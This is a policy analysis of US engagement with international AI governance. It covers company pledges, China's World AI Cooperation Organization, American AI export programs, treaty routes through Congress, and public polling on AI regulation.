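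Reagan rejected the deep-sea mining part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives an international authority control over minerals beyond national waters. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits there under American law. The United States has thus followed only the rules that suit it. American AI companies might similarly adopt an international testing standard that helped them sell abroad, even if their government had not joined the body that wrote it. They would have less reason to follow a limit on training, which would restrict them as the mining rules restrict mining companies.

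American absence may even help other governments agree. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the countries remaining in the World Health Organization might not have reached their pandemic treaty if the United States had taken part in the negotiations. They acknowledge that the treaty may cover fewer countries as a result. An AI agreement reached without the United States would have a larger gap in coverage, since most of the leading laboratories are American.

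### What AI pledges have changed

The most detailed evidence on AI pledges comes from eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024.

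The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, though Apple had signed only that July. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A careful company might keep its security arrangements secret, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own. The scores also don't show what companies would have done without the pledge. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored highest, but they include the largest developers, which had their own reasons to test models and publish the results. Nobody monitored the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future ones require companies to report publicly on what they did.

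A pledge from the 2024 Seoul summit is easier to check because it had a deadline. Companies promised to publish a safety framework for handling severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. By March 2025, the American evaluation group METR listed 12 companies with such policies, while 20 had signed the pledge. The timing suggests that the summit led some companies to publish sooner, though customers and the approaching EU rules may also have done so.

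Publishing a framework is a small change if the company can rewrite it at will. Rost observes that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways some outsiders thought weakened it, no external body could demand a justification. The frameworks also have no common threshold for when an ability is dangerous. The G7's Hiroshima reports are weak evidence of change because they don't show whether a company changed anything in order to report.

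Voluntary codes for governments have a poor record in at least one other field. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a World Health Organization code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Both 11 months and four years after the code's adoption, most of the informed people consulted in four rich countries reported that it had caused no significant change in policy. The researchers attribute this partly to a lack of incentives, penalties and well-funded groups pressing for the code.

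The AI summits have had a more visible effect on governments than that code did. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, South Korea and Canada set up their own within about a year. The EU also based its AI Act's definition of AI largely on the OECD's, which American officials had helped write. In both cases governments already wanted an institute or a definition, and the international body gave them a date or a text to work from.

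National governments have changed companies' conduct much faster than international bodies have. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market, something no summit pledge has done.

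## Whether staying out costs the United States influence

Critics of the American position argue that staying out of international meetings lets China write the rules for AI. The Trump administration thinks countries take their rules from whoever supplies their technology, so it would rather sell AI abroad than negotiate about it. CSIS describes the aim as setting standards in practice by spreading American chips and models. Both sides see China as the competitor, but they disagree about whether it gains more influence through diplomacy or through technology.

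### China's plan and the organization in Shanghai

China began building its own forums before the United States pulled back. In 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which treats AI as a public good and calls for countries to respect each other's sovereignty over it. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI and development. China and Zambia also chair a group of 80 countries and UN entities on AI capacity-building, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026).

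Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. The Chinese text, published as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), calls AI "an international public good" and names the UN as the main channel for AI governance. Its 13 points cover subjects such as computing infrastructure, data standards and safety. Basu thinks Beijing wants developing countries to accept an approach to AI that puts state control ahead of individual liberties.

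Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same event, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. The table follows the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards policy.

| Region | Signed on July 16 | Signed by early August |
|---|---|---|
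| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, Congo (Brazzaville) | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
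| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 or EU country signed at the launch, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out. India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia are also missing from the August list. Signing is weak evidence that a country has taken China's side, because Kazakhstan also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, and Kenya belongs to the network of testing institutes along with the United States.

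### What the organization can do

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. According to an article-by-article analysis by Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a law professor at the University of the Aegean, the organization is meant to train people, encourage open-source work, coordinate members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it.

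A Council of all members decides by consensus if possible. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. By November the agreement had 38 signatories. If all 38 ratify it, 26 members could hold a meeting and 18 of them could carry a decision, so China would have no formal veto. Members pay yearly contributions, and the Council can also accept money from companies and individuals. Any country can apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

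Magliveras thinks the Council could adopt binding AI rules without another treaty. WAICO has not announced any, and governments that joined for training and cheap models may not want binding rules.

The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it on November 6 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and China was the first of the 38 to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives November 26 as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of Russia's decree, so it is unclear whether a third country has ratified.

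WAICO's members have already met in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian official also condemned American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran, although military AI is outside the organization's remit, and no American was there to reply.

### Whether it is mainly display

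Guests at the July discussion organized by Tanner and colleagues called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said, wrongly, that few African countries had joined; ten of the first 29 signatories are African. Veronika Blablová gives a better reason for doubt in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). She thinks the organization mostly combines China's existing bilateral activities under one name.

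The promises so far are modest. Xi announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight for each member of the Group of 77.

In the same CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 warns against dismissing WAICO. An organization that trains officials and brings governments together every year can gradually change what they consider normal, and they may then argue for it in more important forums. Basu expects China to use WAICO to settle positions among friendly governments before UN negotiations. That seems plausible, but WAICO first met in November and has had little time to do this.

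That same month, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin instead recommends observer status and technical work on evaluation over a boycott. Graylin accepts that Beijing wants to set standards and create dependence, but finds that the actual program is mostly training and access to computing, which the UN also wants. An observer would let the United States learn what members were planning while giving up very little, but the observer's presence would give the organization some of the recognition it lacks.

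### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies assemble a "full-stack" package of chips, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications for a particular industry. If the Commerce Department selects a package, American officials promote it abroad. The companies may also get priority review of export licenses and help finding federal financing, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*.

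Kratsios expanded the offer in New Delhi in February 2026. It now included export finance, a scheme for partner countries' own AI companies, the Peace Corps volunteers, and a new Treasury-backed fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also lists a NIST initiative to develop standards for AI agents, so that agents from different companies can work together securely.

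Companies had submitted 78 applications to the exports program by the end of June. On November 16 the department selected 33 packages, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake. It planned to open a second route on November 30 for groups formed around a specific foreign deal. Selection brings government support but not an export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The 33 packages therefore show what American companies want to sell, but they would be evidence of influence only if foreign governments bought them.

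On the same day, the department made some of those sales harder with a new rule that requires licenses for advanced chips sent to five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) lists the countries as Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and reports an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Officials said the five posed a higher risk that chips would be diverted. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had signed the WAICO agreement four months earlier. Because selected packages get priority in licensing, the rule may also push buyers in the five countries toward the program.

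### Whose models other countries use

If suppliers set the rules, the number of people using each country's models should matter more than the number of governments in WAICO. The available figures don't show which country is ahead. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded nearly a billion times by August. Kratsios said in February that a billion people used the leading American platforms. Downloads can't be compared with users, because one developer may download a model 50 times while testing it and a single copy may serve a million people.

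Chinese models can now compete on quality as well as price. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the WAICO signing, and in August it ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two Claude models. It is open-weight and much cheaper to run than the leading American models.

Officials whom J.D. Capelouto of Semafor met in Geneva were choosing AI technology from both the United States and China. In *Token diplomacy*, Capelouto (2026) quotes the head of Tanzania's ICT commission, who said "America leads the pack" but was planning a national model that could build on either country's technology. Chinese companies built Tanzania's fiber network, and the country has signed the WAICO agreement, but neither had committed it to Chinese AI. Cameroon, another signatory, was testing a model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Singapore, which had not signed by August, seemed comfortable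 with Chinese models.

Whether suppliers set the rules also depends on how they supply the technology. A company can set conditions of use for a closed model but gives up most of that control when it publishes an open one. A ministry that uses a Chinese open model without changing its settings may still get answers that reflect Beijing's view of Taiwan, but that is a much weaker form of control. Suppliers of American closed models have more power over users, which also gives foreign governments a reason to avoid those models.

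China may keep more control over its AI technology. In July, press reports said officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The draft export controls that followed in October exempt technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The EU is a counterexample to the American claim. European companies build few of the most capable models, but the EU can impose obligations on American developers because its market is large.

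### Technical standards bodies

Technical standards are detailed specifications, such as how to measure a system's accuracy or what data it must record. In most standards bodies, experts from companies and governments submit proposals and argue over drafts for months or years. Few countries have the resources to write their own specifications, so many copy the finished standards into law or purchasing rules.

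Capelouto gives two examples of Chinese influence at the UN. Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries adopted. China led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving after a workshop in Shanghai.

Neither case clearly shows the United States losing influence because it was absent. The United States belongs to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets standards for telecommunications, and its membership did not stop Chinese companies from shaping standards in the UN system. All the major car-making powers supported the driving rules, so China's leadership in the drafting didn't produce a text that its competitors found unacceptable. In both cases China gained influence by doing more of the work. The United States could lose influence this way even if it attended every meeting, and it could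 regain influence by sending more engineers with better proposals.

CSIS looked at China's wider standards effort and found that heavy spending had brought "mixed results". Two successes are too few to show how often Chinese proposals win, or whether they win more often now. The standards for AI agents will be a better test, because the work is new and both countries want to lead it. Guests at Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought the two countries might end up with separate standards.

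### American companies in the room

American companies attend many of the meetings that their government avoids or treats as minor. Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented in Geneva in July 2026, though the heads of the leading AI laboratories did not attend. Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also joined the AI for Good Global Commission, a UN-linked group of about 44 members, among them the leaders of countries including Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore. But few large American technology companies attended the July conference in Shanghai, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

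These companies give the United States some influence, because other governments want their investment and know they understand the technology. But each company speaks only for itself. At the UN launch in September 2025, Meta urged countries to follow America's AI Action Plan, while Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. Companies also have no vote when governments negotiate a text, and can't offer lower tariffs, security or aid in return for a change of wording.

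China sent officials and executives together to Geneva. Capelouto describes dozens of them in a side room, explaining to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries how open models could help their economies. American companies could make a similar offer, but only an American official could tell a minister whether Washington would keep allowing the exports.

### The June 2026 withdrawal and the allies

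That question became urgent when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for 19 days starting June 12. Capelouto reports that the withdrawal caused massive disruption for foreign companies and governments that used the models. Cameron Kerry, who helped organize the July discussion, titled his Brookings article *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes to export American AI*.

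The withdrawal hurt the American strategy more directly than any absence from the UN did. A country that runs its tax office or hospitals on an American model accepts American terms only as long as it trusts that the model will stay available. Blablová thinks quick changes in American policy make China look like the more reliable partner. Guests at the July discussion said several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford, or were combining the two.

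However, allied governments did not break with Washington. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and seven other partners joined Pax Silica on June 25 and 26, while the models were still unavailable. They had probably decided to join before June 12, and they needed secure supplies of chips and minerals regardless of what happened to Anthropic. But a government that considered the United States too unreliable to work with could have waited. Requests for reassurance are the clearest sign of damage, but the evidence for them comes from anonymous remarks. Governments that want a second supplier may take a year or more to change their systems, so the full effect could appear later.

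Joining the UN bodies would not have prevented the withdrawal, because neither body has authority over American export controls. Allies might have had some warning if Washington had regularly consulted them, which it could do through the G7 or directly.

### Texts written with and without the United States

No one can know how governments would have written a UN text with the United States fully involved, so any influence lost by staying out can only be estimated from comparisons. One of the better comparisons is the resolution on military AI, which the United States supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025. The text changed little, and American opposition neither weakened it nor let China rewrite it.

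The November 2026 vote on Russia's draft is limited evidence that staying out costs the United States influence. The draft passed by 22 votes over American and European objections. To defeat it, the United States would have had to persuade about a dozen supporters to switch sides. That might have been easier if it had spent the year working with developing countries on AI, but the effort might still have failed, because many of those countries wanted the draft's passages on sharing technology.

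The history of the internet counts against both claims, because even with a presence in the institutions and a lead in the technology, the United States did not get other governments to keep its rules. American officials promoted an open internet for decades, and American companies supplied much of the technology. Yet Basu notes that Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia have all tightened control over what people can see online, mainly for domestic political reasons.

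The United States has visibly influenced outcomes by taking part where it held the chair or could block agreement. It got its language on sovereignty into the G20 statement that China signed, and it helped keep a binding commitment out of the November agreement on autonomous weapons. The common understandings due at the UN in May 2027 also depend on agreement among governments, so an American delegation would have more power over that text than it has in a General Assembly vote.

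## What Congress and the public would support

The United States could send a full delegation to the New York session in May 2027 without a vote in Congress, but a binding AI treaty would need the support of more senators than either party has had since the 1960s.

### Four ways to join

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Democrats won 56 seats in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so 11 Republicans would have to join them even if every Democrat voted yes. Executive agreements also bind the country but do not need this consent, as Mulligan (2018) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, written for the Congressional Research Service.

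Congress can also approve an agreement through an ordinary law, as it did when the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948. This takes a majority in both houses, though Senate rules usually require 60 votes there. Four Republicans would then be enough, provided the president signed the bill.

A president can also make some binding agreements alone, but cannot use them to override a statute or spend money that Congress has not provided. A political commitment is the least binding option and need not be written down. The understanding between Trump and Xi about humans in military decisions is an example, if Bessent described it correctly.

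| What the United States would join | Likely route | Approval in Congress | How a later president could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue, Scientific Panel, OECD work on AI | None; it already belongs to the UN and the OECD | None | Stop taking part |
| Summit declarations, G7 code, testing network | Political commitment | None | Disown it at any time |
| Incident channel with China | Political commitment or presidential agreement | None | Close it, after any notice the text requires |
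| A new organization with yearly dues | Agreement backed by a law | Both houses | Leave under the organization's rules |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Give notice and leave |
| A body that inspects American laboratories | Treaty or law, plus laws to carry it out | Two-thirds of the Senate, or both houses | Leave, though the domestic laws would remain |

Senate approval makes an agreement harder to join but not much harder to leave. The Senate consented to the UN climate convention in 1992, and Trump still ordered the country out in January 2026. The Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has that power. Congress can try to protect a particular treaty, as it did in 2023 with a law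 that bars presidents from withdrawing the country from NATO without the Senate's consent or a new act of Congress.

Domestic laws are more durable. If Congress required companies to test models to an international standard, they would have to keep testing until Congress repealed the law, even if a president withdrew the United States from the body that wrote the standard. Many treaties and executive agreements need domestic laws anyway, because American agencies otherwise have no authority to enforce the terms, according to a Congressional Research Service summary reproduced by Soto (2015) in *Congressional Research*.

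Inspections would probably take the longest to put in place. In 1998 the United States signed an agreement to give the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access to American civilian nuclear sites. The Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed the law to carry it out in 2006, and the agreement took effect in 2009. It lets the government keep inspectors away from anything that involves national security. An AI agreement with a similar exception would exclude many of the sites a rival most wanted to inspect.

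### The unratified convention

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the United States has not ratified it. The closest precedent for ratification is the Council's cybercrime convention, which the United States signed in 2001 and the Senate approved in 2006 with the president's support.

The AI convention requires fairly little of the United States. It exempts national security and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. A future president might therefore argue that existing American law meets its requirements and join without the Senate, as President Barack Obama did in 2013 with a treaty on mercury pollution. Senators would probably object, and the next president could leave. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote and has since left it twice.

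Trump could also disown the signature, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with Bill Clinton's signature on the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

Only the president can conclude an agreement with other countries. The incoming Democratic majorities can pass laws, hold hearings and withhold money, but they cannot ratify the convention while Trump declines to. His term runs until January 2029.

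### What members of Congress have proposed

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have made the most internationally ambitious proposal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence in the United States and make it American policy to prevent it everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Before Trump met Xi in May 2026, Sanders urged them to let scientists draw up red lines and to make progress toward a treaty, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*.

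A law like this could set a goal, but a president who disliked it could raise the subject once and then drop it. The bill also covers even AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so governments that agreed to a ban in principle might disagree about whether some existing models already broke it.

The Great American AI Act, a June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, takes the allies-only approach. It would have the Energy Department and NIST form coalitions with "like-minded governments" to promote American standards and share advice on cybersecurity. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it expressly excludes China. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the American testing center, ten times its present budget, which might do more for the testing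 network than any new declaration.

The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The three main proposals on frontier AI focus on developers in the United States. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

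- **FRONTIER Act.** Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since been rewriting it. A July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that incorporate widely accepted "national, international, and industry approaches".
- **SAFE AI Act.** Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on November 19. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes domestic duties such as incident reporting, though Beyer called the outline a roadmap to a safer future "for the country and the world".
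- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3 to put the most advanced development under federal oversight. In October he had described the pressure to cut corners as a collective action problem for the whole industry globally, but the remedy he offered was federal, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

The phrase in the FRONTIER Act summary could require American companies to take the testing network's methods into account if those methods became widely accepted. The requirement would come from American law, so the United States would not need to join anything new. But the phrase leaves plenty of room for argument about which approaches count as widely accepted.

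Domestic rules would also help existing agreements work. The US government cannot warn China about an accident if no company has reported it. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give companies 15 days to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a global halt, makes a related argument for a testing bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, predicting that such domestic institutions would make the United States more credible in international talks.

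One form of opposition in Congress is hostility to the UN itself. Senator Mike Lee and Representative Chip Roy's DEFUND Act of 2025 would end American membership in the UN and all payments to it, so it would also cut off the UN's AI work. Congress has restricted UN funding before on a smaller scale. Laws from the 1990s bar payments to UN agencies that admit Palestine as a member, which led the United States to stop paying UNESCO in 2011. A funding ban that covered only the UN's AI work would have less effect, since the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue charge no dues. It could still block donations to the Panel and perhaps spending on a delegation.

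The other form is distrust of China, which has much wider support. Lau and colleagues report that Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both want chip restrictions in the annual defense bill. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which could be included in that bill, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Its supporters want to protect the American lead. But access to chips is one of the few things Washington could offer Beijing in return for limits on AI, and under a permanent ban a president would need a new law to offer the most advanced ones.

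### What the polls asked

*Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (Fox News, 2026) reports the most direct recent poll result. On May 15–18, 2026, pollsters asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI rules or act independently. Voters split 51% to 49% in favor of coordination, a tie given the 3-point margin of error. Six in ten Democrats favored coordinating, and the same share of Republicans favored acting alone.

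In the same poll, 80% wanted regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Since 49% wanted to act independently, at least 29% must have wanted both. Among Republicans, 77% put protection first and about 60% preferred independence, so the overlap is at least about 37%. Many voters who care about safety therefore don't think it requires working with other countries.

The result was very different when a survey asked about a particular danger. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that 74% of 1,202 adults surveyed from July 30 to August 7, 2025, said the United States should work toward a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce the ban. Support was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats. Four months later, the United States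 voted against a UN resolution that only encouraged further talks on such weapons.

Republican support for international action was about 40% in one poll and 75% in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions. The poll on AI rules offered "act independently" as an attractive alternative, while the weapons survey asked only for a yes or no on the treaty. Autonomous weapons are also easier to picture than "AI rules". A voter could consistently want Congress to write the rules for chatbots and a treaty to ban autonomous weapons.

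The surveys differed in other ways too, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of wording. People in the weapons survey read a briefing and arguments on both sides, including the objection that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who ignored it. The arguments for the treaty persuaded 74% to 81% of them, according to the University of Maryland, where the Program for Public Consultation is based. The program's questionnaire had also described biased decisions and other AI failures earlier, which may have made people more receptive to regulation. The sample came from opt-in online panels. Support had been higher in 2024, at 81%.

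Other polls find strong support for domestic regulation. An Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) poll of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the party split as 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Together with the Fox result, this suggests that many Republicans agree with Kratsios that each country should make its own rules, but want stricter rules than his administration has asked Congress for.

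The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Most preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules, and the institute reports that this held when it changed the wording. The institute campaigns for AI safety measures, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. The finding is also about how to oversee AI, and a voter can want binding standards and an off switch without wanting any foreign government involved.

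Survey questions about China often measure rivalry. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how important it was for the United States to lead in AI, and whether it or China was ahead. People who want the United States to lead can also want a hotline with China for AI accidents, so even if a large majority called leadership very important, that would be weak evidence that the public opposes a deal with Beijing.

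None of these results is about the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, and most voters have probably never heard of either. A fair poll question would name the body and explain that it cannot make rules. The answers might change considerably if the pollster added that China also takes part.

A president could join either UN body without waiting for such a poll. Public opinion would matter more to the 11 Republican senators whose votes a treaty would need. Those senators could cite the three-quarters of Republican respondents who support a ban on autonomous weapons, but only about four in ten Republican voters support coordinating on AI rules in general.
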